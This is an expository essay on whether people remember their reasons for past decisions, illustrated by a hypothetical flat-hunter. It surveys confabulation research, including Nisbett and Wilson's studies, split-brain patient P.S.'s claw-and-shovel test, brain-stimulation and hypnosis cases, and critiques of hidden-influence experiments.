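# Whether People Remember the Reasons for Their Own Past Actions and Decisions

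## What remembering a reason involves

When people explain why they left a job or why they married, they may be remembering what moved them. They may also be inferring it from what they know about themselves, or putting an explanation together as they speak, and they may be unable to tell which they are doing. The modern debate in psychology usually starts with *Telling More Than We Can Know*, in which Nisbett and Wilson (1977) doubted that people have direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. Philosophers have worked on the related question of what it is to act for a reason.

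To remember the reason for an action, a person must have known it when acting and still know it later. She may have forgotten a reason she once knew. If she never knew it, she cannot remember it, though she may work it out.

### One flat and three answers to "why"

Suppose Ines looks at four flats and signs for the last one. It costs £80 a month less than any of the others and is ten minutes' walk from her office, and she happens to see it on the only sunny afternoon of the search. She has the low rent in mind when she signs, but if it had been raining, she would have hesitated and probably kept looking. A year later a colleague asks why she took the flat, and Ines says, "It was close to work."

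The low rent is her motivating reason, the consideration that she saw as favouring the flat and acted on. The sunshine is a cause of her choice because it affected what she chose, whether or not she noticed. The short walk is a justification she offers afterwards. It counts in favour of the flat, and she knew about it when she signed, but it was not why she signed.

Philosophers draw similar distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes reasons that favour an action, reasons that motivate the person and reasons that explain what the person did. Its main example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. She has not, so there is no infidelity to favour the killing. Her supposed infidelity still motivates him, and his belief in it explains what he does. Othello could therefore be right about his reason even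 though he is wrong about his wife. Similarly, if the letting agent had misquoted the rent, Ines would still be right to say that she took the flat for its low rent.

On this usage, feelings and aims are not motivating reasons. Jealousy drives Othello, but he weighs what he thinks Desdemona has done, not his jealousy, as a reason for murder. Likewise, being sick of viewings may push Ines to sign without her counting it as a merit of the flat. A full account of her choice therefore includes more than her reasons, and she has not necessarily misreported them if she leaves out the sunshine. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly objects that sceptics about introspection demand that people detect the causes of a decision process, when the proper object of introspection is the process itself. This helps Ines if she claims only that she was thinking about the rent, which can be true even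 if the weather mattered, but not if she claims that nothing except the rent influenced her.

A person can also have two reasons for an action and act on only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has two reasons to hoover early, that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, but acts on just one of them. In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson used this possibility to argue that reasons are causes of action. The same possibility is the main source of error in later reports. Ines, for example, can correctly list every merit of her flat and still be wrong about which one led her to choose it.

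The words of an answer also do not show how the speaker arrived at it. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, imagines three shoppers who each take the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and, when asked about their choice, say that they took the brightest. Sylvia took the pair because she believed it was the brightest, so she reports her reason correctly, although her belief is false. Roberto took the pair because of its position and then comes up with the brightness as an explanation. Swati also took it because of its position, but she hears the question as a request for a good reason to choose that pair, and she supplies one.

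### Five steps from the act to the answer

Ines can give a true answer from memory only if the low rent made a difference to her choice and she noticed that it did. She must then retain this for a year, recall it when the colleague asks, and express it accurately. Any of these steps can fail, and whichever one does, she may give the same answer about the walk to work.

Suppose first that the sunshine alone led Ines to sign, that she would have signed at a higher rent, and that none of the merits she had in mind made any difference. Then her decision had no effective reason for her to remember, and she is wrong if she names any merit as the one that moved her. "Close to work" comes to mind easily because it is a common reason for taking a flat.

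Or the low rent did decide the matter, but Ines had a dozen facts in mind and never registered which one had decided it. She would then have said "close to work" even on the evening she signed. This may sound odd given the common view, described by Wiland (2015) in *Reasons for action*, that people who act for a reason typically know that reason in a distinctively first-personal way. Most philosophical accounts require that the person at least believe the consideration on which she acts, but Ines can believe that the rent is low without knowing that it decided the matter.

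In a third version, Ines knows on the day that she chose the flat for its low rent, and tells her sister. Over the following months the rent rises to match that of the other flats, nothing reminds her that it was ever low, and she walks to the office in ten minutes every morning. Nisbett and Wilson argued that after a delay people may forget the factor that mattered and replace it with factors drawn from their general theories of why people do things, so their explanations should become more stereotyped as time passes. This was a prediction, as almost all the research they reviewed had questioned people immediately, often within seconds. Gantman, Adriaanse and colleagues (2017) mention the everyday case of walking into the next room and forgetting what one came for. People who do that tend to notice that they have forgotten their reason, but Ines doesn't, because the short walk seems a good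 reason for her choice.

Perhaps, though, the reason is still in her memory and the question doesn't bring it to mind. The colleague has just been complaining about the trains, so she thinks of her walk to work. If she saw an old message to her sister ("signed, £80 cheaper than the rest!"), she would remember the true reason immediately. A researcher cannot distinguish this from real forgetting by asking a single question, and has to supply a cue to see whether the reason returns.

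The last failure is in wording the answer. Ines remembers that she took the cheapest of the flats near the office, but shortens this to "close to work". Or she understands the question as Swati did and gives the best argument for the flat. She might also remember the rent but not mention it because she does not want to seem short of money. In that case she is hiding her reason, which is neither a memory failure nor a lack of self-knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people in some of their studies may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish.

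The colleague hears the same confident answer in all five versions. Ines's confidence is easy to understand, because the flat really is close to work, she really does like that about it, and nobody finds the answer strange. *Telling Just What We Know* also objects that sceptics treat introspection and retrospection as one mechanism. Introspection, in the sense of attending to one's own mind while deciding, is part of registering a reason. Retrospection begins once there is something to remember. If someone gives a wrong answer after a year and there is no record from the day of the decision, the error could come from either.

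A true answer does not prove that the steps succeeded, either. Ines may have forgotten everything about the decision, but recall that she was badly paid that year and conclude that the low rent must have been her reason. She is right, but she reached the answer by reconstruction, which means building an account of the past from general knowledge and fragments of memory.

### Why the same answer twice proves little

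Suppose that the colleague asks again a year later and Ines again says "close to work". Her answers are consistent, but both could be false. She may remember what she said before, or she may reason afresh from the same assumptions about why people rent flats and reach the same conclusion. A stated reason is accurate if it agrees with what an independent record or manipulation shows to have influenced the choice, and two interviews with Ines provide neither.

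Inconsistent answers are just as hard to interpret. A person who names the rent the first time and the walk the second may have forgotten her real reason by the second interview, or identified it only then. She may also have acted for both reasons and mentioned one each time. Repeated interviews measure retention if the first answer was correct, but they cannot show by themselves that it was.

### What can serve as a check

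Gantman and colleagues point out that it is often difficult or impossible to establish what caused a behaviour in everyday life, so researchers look for situations in which they already know a relevant cause. The most direct way is to plant one. For example, a letting agent could bake bread before a random half of the viewings and change nothing else. If more people take the flat when it smells of bread, the smell made a difference, and a researcher can ask the new tenants whether it did. However, this only shows a difference between groups, and any particular tenant might have signed anyway. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that a planted factor may be necessary for a response without being sufficient, so people who name something else may be right that it mattered more.

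A variant changes the outcome rather than the causes. The researcher secretly hands people the option they turned down and asks why they chose it. If someone then praises a feature that only the rejected option has, that feature cannot be why they made their original choice.

Nobody can read off from one signature what counted with Ines. Her flat was cheaper and nearer than its rivals, so her choice fits a person who cares only about rent and equally a person who cares only about the walk. With many choices, a statistical model can separate the two. Let Ines rate forty listings, and fit

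rating = a + (b × rent) + (c × minutes to work) + (d × daylight).

The fitted values of b, c and d, put on a common scale, estimate her attribute weights, or how much each feature counts in her choices. The researcher then asks her to state the weights and compares her answers with the estimates. Nisbett and Wilson discuss older studies of this kind, in which clinical psychologists diagnosed patients from test scores or stockbrokers judged shares by indicators such as growth potential. The method needs listings in which the features vary independently. If every cheap flat is far from the office, no model can separate the effects of price and distance on Ines's choices. A good match also does not show that she looked inward. Clinicians, as Nisbett and Wilson observe, learn in training how much each score should count, and could probably have stated their weights before they saw any patients.

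Ines's message to her sister records what she took her reason to be at the time of the decision, so a researcher can use it to test how well she remembers that reason later. It cannot show that she was right about her reason. Daryl Bem and McConnell used this kind of check for attitudes in 1970. They led students to write essays against their own views, then asked them what they had thought a week earlier, which the researchers had on file.

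The observer comparison addresses the problem of the well-trained clinician, that a person may be right about herself for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. It gives strangers the same outward information that Ines had and asks them why someone would take that flat. Nisbett and Wilson propose that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it "exceeds in accuracy that obtained from observers" who have a general description of the situation. If observers are as accurate as the person, they add, there is no need to suppose that the person draws on what Bem called "a fount of privileged knowledge". Suppose that a check of the right kind exists for 100 tenants, and that 70 of them name the factor that moved them. If strangers also get 70 right, the tenants' success is no evidence of introspective access, meaning knowledge of one's own mental process that does not come from watching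 one's behaviour or from general theories about people. If strangers get only 50 right, the tenants' 20 additional correct answers still need to be explained.

A tie does not show that tenants lack access to their reasons, because Ines might remember her reason while the stranger guesses it. The comparison can distinguish remembering from guessing only when people acted for a reason that outsiders would not expect. If the tenants do better, they may just have more facts. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may have asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, then checked that his six worst enemies were absent. That check uses private information, which gives him an advantage over a stranger without requiring any access to his own mind. A fair comparison would have to give the stranger the list of enemies.

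### Two senses of "confabulation"

A sincere but false or ungrounded account is usually called "confabulation". Gantman and colleagues trace the word to clinical psychology, where it described how patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder with severe amnesia, recounted as memories events that had never happened or had happened much earlier in their lives. Writers later extended the term to patients who deny their own illness, to split-brain patients (whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain), and eventually to healthy people explaining their own conduct.

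Bortolotti illustrates the clinical sense with Henry, whose memory is impaired by damage to the frontal part of his brain. He says he has been married for four months, when it has been thirty years. Asked how he can then have four children, he says that they are adopted, which is also false. He gives the second answer to defend the first, and he believes both. But Henry is wrong about the events of his life, which could be checked against a marriage certificate. Ines knows which flat she took and when, and she may remember everything about the decision very well except her reason for it. Cases like Henry's are therefore little evidence about whether healthy people know their reasons, and a healthy person's wrong explanation is not a sign of amnesia.

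In both, the speaker lacks the relevant information, does not realise it, and answers anyway. Bortolotti therefore prefers to define confabulation by its poor grounding rather than its falsity, since an ungrounded answer can be true by accident. If Ines said "the rent" with complete assurance but no grounds, she would be confabulating even though her answer was correct. If she said "it must have been the rent, I was broke that year", she would not be confabulating, because she would be openly inferring the reason from evidence.

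### Which studies can test which steps

In most of the famous experiments, researchers ask people about their reasons within minutes of the act, so the experiments mainly test whether people registered what moved them. Few track people's memory of a reason over months. Researchers can add an observer comparison to any design that independently checks what moved the choice. None of the designs below isolates the last step, stating the reason. To do that, researchers would have to vary how they ask.

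| Kind of study | What the answer is checked against | Steps it can test | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurological cases, such as split-brain patients | A cause that the researcher knows and the patient cannot report | Registering | Seconds to minutes |
| Hidden influences | A planted cause | Operating (across a group), registering | Seconds to minutes |
| Swapped choices | The option the person really chose | Keeping and retrieving the choice itself | Seconds to minutes |
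| Stated weights against a record of decisions | Attribute weights fitted to many choices | Operating, registering | Minutes |
| Memory experiments | The options as the person first saw them | Keeping, retrieving (mostly of the options) | Minutes or longer |
| Repeated field interviews | The person's own first answer | Keeping, retrieving, if the first answer was true | Months or longer |

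## Split-brain patients and others who explain actions whose cause they cannot see

The most famous demonstrations that people make up reasons for their actions come from studies of epilepsy patients. Surgeons had cut these patients' corpus callosum, the large bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two hemispheres of the brain, to treat seizures that no drug controlled. After the operation, a researcher can prompt a patient to act through one hemisphere while keeping the prompt from the other, which controls speech in most people. The researcher then knows what caused the action and can compare that cause with the patient's explanation.

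### Showing a picture to one hemisphere

The left hemisphere receives what a person sees to the right of the point she is looking at, and the right hemisphere receives what she sees to the left of it. Normally the corpus callosum passes the information across, so a healthy person can name an object on either side. *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) recounts how Michael Gazzaniga used this arrangement to test split-brain patients in the early 1960s, when he was a graduate student of the brain researcher Roger Sperry. He projected a stimulus to one side of a screen for about a quarter of a second, too briefly for the patient to turn her eyes to it. Patients could name a stimulus on the right. When it appeared on the left, they could not name it but could point to it or pick it up with the left hand, which the right hemisphere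 mainly controls.

Outside the laboratory, patients can move their eyes, so both hemispheres soon receive the same view. The psychologist Dahlia Zaidel describes most changes after the surgery as subtle.

### The claw and the shovel

In the 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux gave the best-known test to a patient they called P.S. They flashed a snow scene on his left, which went to his right hemisphere, and a chicken claw on his right, which went to his left hemisphere. P.S. then had to point to cards that went with what he had seen. Both hemispheres could see the cards, according to Weber State University's *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject*. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand, to match the claw, and a shovel with his left, to match the snow.

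When the researchers asked him why, he replied that the claw went with the chicken and, according to Gazzaniga's picture caption for The Planetary Society, that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed". His explanation of the claw was correct, but his left hand had picked the shovel because of the snow. He does not seem to have noticed any difference between the two explanations. In the version given in *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* (2014), he began with "Oh, that's simple", which is not how people usually talk when they know they are guessing.

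His answer makes sense given what he knew. P.S. knew that he was supposed to pick cards that matched what he saw. The only picture he could name was a claw, and he could see his left hand on a shovel. Anyone with those facts would look for a link between chickens and shovels, and a dirty shed is an obvious one. A stranger with the same facts would probably have given the same answer, so by the standard of the observer comparison it is no evidence of introspective access. His explanation for choosing the chicken is no evidence of it either, although that explanation was true.

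P.S. may also have understood the question differently from the researchers. In a matching task, "Why the shovel?" can mean "How does a shovel match?", and saying that a shed needs cleaning is a reasonable answer. If so, he was like Bortolotti's shopper Swati. The researchers could have found out which question he was answering by asking whether he had been thinking of the shed when he pointed.

### "Stand up" and "walk"

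In tests that used commands instead of cards to match, the researchers flashed a written instruction on the left, P.S. carried it out, and the experimenter asked aloud, "Why did you do that?" After "stand up", he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch." A textbook chapter, Macmillan's *Our Divided Brain*, describes a patient who begins to walk after the command "walk" and explains, "I'm going into the house to get a Coke."

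Here the cause is clear, because P.S. would presumably have stayed in his chair if the words had not appeared. But the explanation is harder to check than the one about the shed. Someone who has just stood up may really feel like stretching, and someone who finds himself walking may really want a Coke, even though he would be wrong to think that this wish made him move.

In their 2020 history, LeDoux and colleagues call the stretching answer "pure confabulation" because the instruction had not reached the hemisphere that produced the answer. They write that researchers at the time explained it with the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that a mismatch between what people expect and what happens is stressful, and that they try to reduce it. On this account, P.S. noticed his body doing something he had not initiated, and giving a reason for it relieved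 the stress.

Stress may not be needed to explain P.S.'s answers. He could have inferred a cause from what he could see, as people do when asked about a stranger's behaviour. The dissonance account implies that he was uncomfortable before he answered, but LeDoux and colleagues describe him as untroubled by these episodes, so any discomfort must have passed very quickly. An experiment could measure it, for instance by recording sweating between the action and the answer.

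### How often did patients say "I don't know"?

If P.S. gave a false reason nearly every time, he was largely unable to notice that he didn't know the real one. But if he usually said "I don't know" and the researchers wrote down the memorable exceptions, he mostly did notice.

Published accounts suggest that split-brain patients commonly invented reasons for their actions, but they don't give a rate. LeDoux and colleagues wrote in 2020 that P.S. "routinely" produced a story that made sense of his actions, but they didn't report the number of trials. *Our Divided Brain* states flatly that patients do not reply "I don't know", but gives no figures. In an interview with Big Think, Gazzaniga recalled that made-up answers came "flooding out" when he and his colleagues asked patients why they had done something.

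It is also unclear how many patients confabulated. The shed and stretching examples both come from P.S. Another famous patient, Joe, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left. According to de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, Joe's commentary showed a complete absence of insight into why his hand had drawn it. This would count as confabulation only if he also made up a reason.

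To measure how often split-brain patients confabulate, researchers would have to fix the number of trials in advance and send some commands to the speaking hemisphere for comparison. Someone who did not know which hemisphere had received each command would then sort the answers into correct, false, hedged and "don't know". Hedged answers such as "I must have wanted to stretch" need their own category because the patient is openly inferring a reason, not confabulating one.

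The wording of anecdotes is also easy to lose. In 1977 P.S. spelled out "automobile race" with Scrabble letters as the job he would choose. In the 2020 history, which shares an author with the original report, his answer appears as "race car driver". That change doesn't matter, but the evidence about invented reasons also reaches readers as short quotations, and leaving out an "I suppose" would misrepresent what the patient had done.

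Researchers can misinterpret a striking response even when they record it correctly. Gazzaniga and a colleague once flashed "bow" to one hemisphere and "arrow" to the other, and the patient drew a bow and arrow, apparently having combined the two words. They then tried "sky" and "scraper", which are harder to combine in a drawing, and the patient did not draw a tall building. The researchers concluded that the hemispheres had taken turns controlling the drawing hand, and that the bow and the arrow had been combined only on the paper.

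### The interpreter hypothesis

Gazzaniga explained the patients' answers by proposing that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that produces explanations for actions and moods after they have occurred. He applied this idea to people in general, not only those who have had brain surgery, and wrote in his caption to the claw test that the left brain is "always trying to explain our actions". On this view, many separate brain processes produce behaviour, and the interpreter's explanations make people feel that they are a single mind in charge of it.

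Part of the hypothesis is that the left hemisphere in particular does the explaining. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* calls the evidence for this ample and treats split-brain studies as an especially clear example. But a patient who can speak only with the left hemisphere can give spoken explanations only with that hemisphere, whichever side is better at explaining. Researchers could have avoided this problem with P.S., because he could spell out answers to questions that had reached only his right hemisphere. They could have swapped the pictures, showing the claw to his right hemisphere and the snow to his left, and then had him spell out with his left hand why his right hand was pointing to the shovel. If he had spelled something about a chicken shed, the tendency to explain would not be special to the left hemisphere.

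Extending the hypothesis from split-brain patients to everyone else is a larger step. Suppose Ines, the tenant from the previous section, takes the claw test. Her corpus callosum passes the snow scene across, so she doesn't need to invent a reason when she says that she picked the shovel because of the snow. To apply the hypothesis to her, Gazzaniga has to assume that other processes in her brain affect what she does without reaching speech, as the snow scene did in P.S. That may well be true, but showing it takes experiments with hidden influences on healthy people. Gazzaniga and his colleagues were more cautious in 1977. After seeing P.S. become agitated on a day when his hemispheres gave conflicting ratings, they only asked whether such conflicts between mental systems also occur in the normal brain.

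*Reason and less* (2014) discusses this comparison and warns that the differences may be greater than the similarities. It gives the example of a healthy person who chooses between two similar candidates, favours the more attractive one without realising it, and explains the choice by the candidates' qualifications. This person did at least think about qualifications while choosing, and they may have influenced the decision, whereas nothing suggests that P.S. had thought about chicken sheds before anyone asked him to explain his choice.

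### An unusual patient

P.S.'s right hemisphere handled language better than that of any split-brain patient before him, so he could obey written commands that many other patients' right hemispheres might not have understood. *A Divided Mind* (LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, 1977) reports that he had severe convulsions at about the age of two, with their focus in the left temporal region. He then apparently developed normally until he was ten, when the seizures returned and became untreatable, and surgeons cut his corpus callosum in January 1976. The early seizures may have caused his right hemisphere's unusual language ability, since the left temporal lobe is normally important for language.

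The 1977 study shows how much P.S.'s right hemisphere could do. He sat about a metre from a screen and looked at a dot while the experimenter asked a question with the key words missing, such as "Who blank?" The missing words, "are you?", then appeared on his left for 100 to 150 milliseconds, and he answered with two alphabets of Scrabble letters, mostly using his left hand. He spelled his name, "Paul". When the experimenter asked about his favourite hobby in the same way, he spelled "car". He spelled "automobile race" as the job he would pick, but when the researchers asked him aloud shortly afterwards, he said he would be a draftsman. He could not name the words on his left on any of these trials, which confirms that they had not reached the hemisphere he spoke with.

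P.S.'s results also changed between sessions. In one test he rated sixteen words on a seven-point scale from good to bad, and his right-hemisphere ratings were consistently more negative than his left-hemisphere ones. About a month later he rated sixteen words by how much he liked them, and the two hemispheres agreed exactly on twelve. The second test used different words and a different scale, so it was not a strict repetition, but the change is a reason not to rely too heavily on any one session. LeDoux and colleagues wrote in 1977 that his case shows "what can exist, rather than what necessarily exists normally".

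Myers (1984) argues for treating split-brain patients as representative of the normal brain. The patients Myers has in mind had surgery well after language and other functions had settled on their usual sides, and their hemispheres are otherwise intact. Myers also notes other researchers' worries that the patients are few and differ from one another, and that years of epilepsy or the loss of the connection itself may have altered how their brains work. Myers's argument is reasonable for someone whose brain developed normally before the operation, but it does not fit P.S. well, because he was having left-sided seizures at age two.

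### How divided are the patients?

The usual interpretation of the claw test assumes that no information about the snow scene reached the brain areas that control speech. Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, re-examined how completely the two hemispheres are separated. They tested two patients whose scans confirmed that the corpus callosum was completely cut. As in the classic studies, neither could compare stimuli across the two halves of the visual field. But contrary to the textbook account, they could respond to stimuli on the left with the right hand or in words, as well as with the left hand.

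Pinto also co-wrote the 2020 review by de Haan and colleagues, whose twelve authors come from both sides of the dispute. They report that every patient tested so far can say whether and where a stimulus has appeared, anywhere in the visual field. Patients who told earlier researchers that they saw "nothing" on the left may therefore have meant that they could not identify or name what they saw. Most patients can also judge whether two tilted lines on opposite sides of the midline would meet if extended, but most cannot compare shapes or objects across the midline.

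Pinto, de Haan and Lamme (2017), in *The Split-Brain Phenomenon Revisited*, propose that a split-brain patient is one conscious agent whose perception is split. Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) reply that cross-cueing could explain the same results without a single agent. In cross-cueing, one hemisphere signals the other through the body, for instance with a tiny eye or face movement that reveals where a stimulus appeared. Information may also travel through deeper brain connections that the surgery leaves intact, and each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side.

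Researchers can't easily tell these possibilities apart by watching a patient. In one experiment, they flashed a digit on Joe's left and trained him to guess it aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to correct the guess. He reached the right answer, which looks like one agent helping another. De Haan and colleagues point out that Joe may instead have known the digit all along and used the guessing to find the word for it.

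Time since surgery may also matter. Both patients in the 2017 experiments had their operations decades earlier, and the researchers suggested, according to Discover, that the brain may develop new ways to combine the information. P.S. took the 1977 tests within a year and a half of his operation, so he may have been more divided than they were. The 2020 reviewers concluded that the evidence was insufficient to decide whether a split-brain patient has one consciousness or two. Pinto planned to test more patients, but in the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017) he describes them as "rapidly decreasing in numbers".

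Most of this does not undermine the claw test, because information about what a picture shows crosses poorly between the hemispheres. P.S. may therefore have known that something had appeared on his left without knowing that it was snow. His explanation for choosing the shovel would still be false, though he would have had some reason to doubt it.

The dispute matters more for generalizing to healthy people, because the analogy with them is stronger if Pinto is right that each of these patients is a single agent. If P.S. was two agents, the one who spoke was explaining something the other had done, and his mistake was like a bystander's. If he was one agent with split perception, he himself saw the snow and acted on it but could not say so, which is much closer to what Nisbett and Wilson believe about people in general.

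### Electrodes and hypnosis

Electrical stimulation of the brain can also produce actions whose cause the patient does not perceive. In 1969 the physiologist José Delgado described a patient who turned his head and body slowly from side to side when current reached a site deep in his brain. Delgado repeated the stimulation six times over two days. The patient regarded the movements as his own, and when Delgado asked what he was doing, he gave answers such as "I am looking for my slippers" and "I heard a noise." Delgado said he could not tell whether the current had produced only the movement or a hallucination that made the patient look around. If the patient hallucinated a noise, he reported his reason correctly when he said "I heard a noise."

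A similar doubt applies to a 16-year-old girl whom the neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried and colleagues described in 1998. Electrical stimulation of a small area in her left frontal lobe made her laugh, and she attributed her laughter to whatever was in front of her, including the people standing in the room. But the stimulation also made her feel amused, so the people may really have seemed funny to her.

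Patients do not always invent a reason. Wilder Penfield, who stimulated the brains of awake epilepsy patients before surgery, wrote in 1975 that when he made a patient's hand move this way, the patient would invariably say that Penfield had done it. These patients knew about the electrode, and the movement evidently did not feel like their own. The difference from Delgado's patient suggests that people look for a reason only when an action seems to be theirs, but this is only a guess, because the two striking reports each describe a single patient.

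In posthypnotic suggestion, a hypnotist tells someone to do something after waking and to forget having been told. Albert Moll, a German physician of the late nineteenth century, told a man to wrap a flowerpot in a cloth, put it on the sofa and bow to it three times. The man did so, and explained that the plant had seemed cold and that he had bowed because he was pleased with his idea. Such stories usually come from the hypnotist, with no count of the people who said they had no idea why they had acted. Some subjects may also have remembered the instruction and played along. To address this problem, later experimenters compared the behaviour of hypnotised people with that of people who were only pretending to be hypnotised.

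### Is this forgetting?

The hemisphere P.S. spoke with had never received the picture of snow, so he had not forgotten it when he answered moments after pointing. In terms of the five steps from act to answer, the cause operated but never registered with that hemisphere, which left nothing to keep or retrieve. Ines did know her reason in the version where she tells her sister about the low rent and later forgets it. The claw test cannot show how often people lose reasons they once knew, or how long the loss takes.

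The case of Moll's man is closer to a failure of memory, because he had heard and understood the instruction. But if he did forget it, he forgot it before he touched the flowerpot. He too, unlike Ines, did not know at the time why he was acting.

These cases can support a conditional claim, that if a person has no access to the reason for an action, she may still give a plausible one and not notice that anything is missing. This could happen to Ines after a year if her memory of the low rent has gone completely. She might also notice the gap and say that she can't remember, and P.S.'s case does not help us predict which. He had seconds to connect a picture of a claw with a hand on a shovel, whereas Ines has lived in the flat for a year and has forgotten her reasons for other decisions before.

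The researchers could have adapted the claw test to measure memory by asking P.S.'s right hemisphere about the shovel, then asking again after an hour and after a day. He might have been able to answer by spelling "snow". If he spelled it at first but could not later, even with a hint, that would be evidence he had forgotten a reason he once had. They could also have asked him aloud the next day. If he repeated the story about the shed, he might by then have been remembering his own explanation.

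## Experiments that plant a hidden influence and ask people why they acted

The split-brain patient P.S. could not know why his left hand chose the shovel. To find out whether people with intact brains also explain actions whose causes they have missed, researchers introduce a cause themselves, much as a letting agent might bake bread before a random half of viewings. They then ask people why they acted, usually starting with an open question and following it with a direct question about the planted factor.

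People explaining why they acted can mistakenly leave out a factor that influenced them or credit one that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper gives examples of both errors, though critics have argued ever since about whether the people in those studies were mistaken.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

In the best-known study, Nisbett and Wilson ran what looked like consumer surveys in shops. They originally tried to manipulate the smell of the clothes on display, which failed, but they noticed that people favoured whatever lay furthest to the right. In one survey, 378 passers-by compared four different nightgowns, and in the other, 52 compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Each person said which item was the best quality, and then why. Almost four times as many people chose the rightmost pair of stockings as the leftmost.

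Nobody mentioned position as a reason for their choice. When the interviewer asked directly whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance.

Like Bortolotti's Sylvia, these shoppers could be wrong about the stockings and still right about their reasons. Whether they were depends on how position affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people may have carried over a shopper's habit of holding off on the first things they see. In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), Newell and Shanks turn this into an objection, which they credit to Smith and Miller's 1978 reply to the original paper. People in the study tended to look at the pairs one at a time from left to right. A shopper who follows the rule "if this pair is no worse than the one before, prefer it" could replace each pair with the next and end up with the rightmost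 without considering its position. She compared quality at each step, so she is right to mention quality and to deny that position was her reason.

Newell and Shanks add that, by Nisbett and Wilson's logic, someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the one they saw on Thursday has been unconsciously influenced by the day of the week. Ines also signed for the last of four flats, and it would be strange to tell her that she really chose it because it came fourth.

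The objection fits some shoppers better than others. Anyone who followed the rule strictly would have taken the rightmost pair, but some people took the leftmost. The rule also shows only that the last pair is no worse than the others. A shopper who saw no difference while choosing and then praised her pair's finer weave made up that part of her answer, as Bortolotti's Roberto did. (The philosopher Constantine Sandis draws a related distinction between a person's reasons and whatever led her to have them.) Nisbett and Wilson could have asked people whether they had compared the pairs one by one. They could also have handed over the pairs one at a time, so that the last one was sometimes on the left. If people still preferred the last one, the order of inspection would be causing the preference.

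According to Newell and Shanks, a test of awareness should be reliable (free of outside pressures such as the wish to look sensible), relevant (about the information people actually used), immediate (given during the choice or straight after it) and sensitive (given with the same cues in view). The stockings interview was immediate enough, but by their account it asked about the wrong thing.

### "Tide" and the swinging cord

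Another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies avoids this problem because people had deliberately learned the planted material. They had 81 male psychology students memorise word pairs, such as "ocean–moon", and later name the first example of a category that came to mind. Students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Eight such pairs raised the share of students giving the intended answer from 10% to 20% on average.

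When students were asked why they had said "Tide", they explained that it was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could still recall nearly all of the pairs. So they remembered the planted influence but had not connected it with their answer.

But many of the students may have been right. Out of 100 who learned the pair, about 20 would say "Tide", and about 10 of those would have said it anyway. For those 10, "my mother uses it" could be true, but nobody can tell which 10 they are. Smith and Miller similarly object that Nisbett and Wilson define causality in a way that leaves participants unable to identify it. This objection explains why a student could not be sure that the pair had affected him, but not why so few students raised the possibility.

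When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that these had probably had an effect. To see whether this was real awareness, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by their estimate of the number who had been influenced. The result ranged from 0% for some of the eight answers, where no student reported a real influence, to 244% for another, where more than twice as many students claimed to have been influenced as probably were. This is what one would expect if students were judging whether a link sounded likely. The high figure may be partly due to a small denominator, though. If only two students were influenced and five said they were, the ratio would be 250%.

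Nisbett and Wilson cited a 1931 paper by Norman Maier as a clearer example of people preferring a plausible cause to the true one. Maier hung two cords from the ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving, and the person usually found the solution within 45 seconds. When Maier immediately asked how they had thought of it, people said things like "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned Maier's hint.

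Maier also showed some people a decoy before the hint by twirling a weight on a cord, which he had established was no help. All of these people said that the decoy had helped them and denied that the moving cord had. They probably chose the decoy because it looks more like the solution. Their answers also cast doubt on whether the third who correctly named the hint knew it had helped them, since they may have named it only because they had no better candidate.

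Nisbett and Wilson admit that this was only one kind of problem, and a spatial one that people might find hard to put into words. Maier's question also differs from most questions about reasons, because he was asking where an idea had come from. When the colleague asks Ines why she took her flat, he wants to know what she saw in it, and she could answer that correctly without knowing what had made her think of rent.

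### Blaming the noise

In other studies, the planted factor had no effect, but people still said it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Omitting it made no detectable difference to how moving they found the passage, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the emotional impact. Students who had not read it predicted it would have done so for them too.

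In a study with 90 students, some watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor, and others watched it out of focus. Neither disturbance changed the average ratings of the film, but 55% of the students who heard the saw said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Only 27% of the students who saw the blurred film said the same about the poor focus.

Adair and Spinner, in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), argue that Nisbett and Wilson's data are undermined by demand characteristics, the cues from which participants work out what an experimenter expects. The film study is easy to criticise on these grounds because the experimenter apologised for the poor conditions and then asked students to mark which of their ratings these had affected. Students might well have marked something out of politeness. Nisbett and Wilson concede that such pressures could have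 contributed to their results for factors that had no effect.

The noise could also have affected individual students without changing the average rating. It may have irritated some students and made others concentrate harder, lowering some ratings and raising others. If so, a student who said the saw had lowered her rating would be right. The study cannot show whether this happened, because each student rated the film only once.

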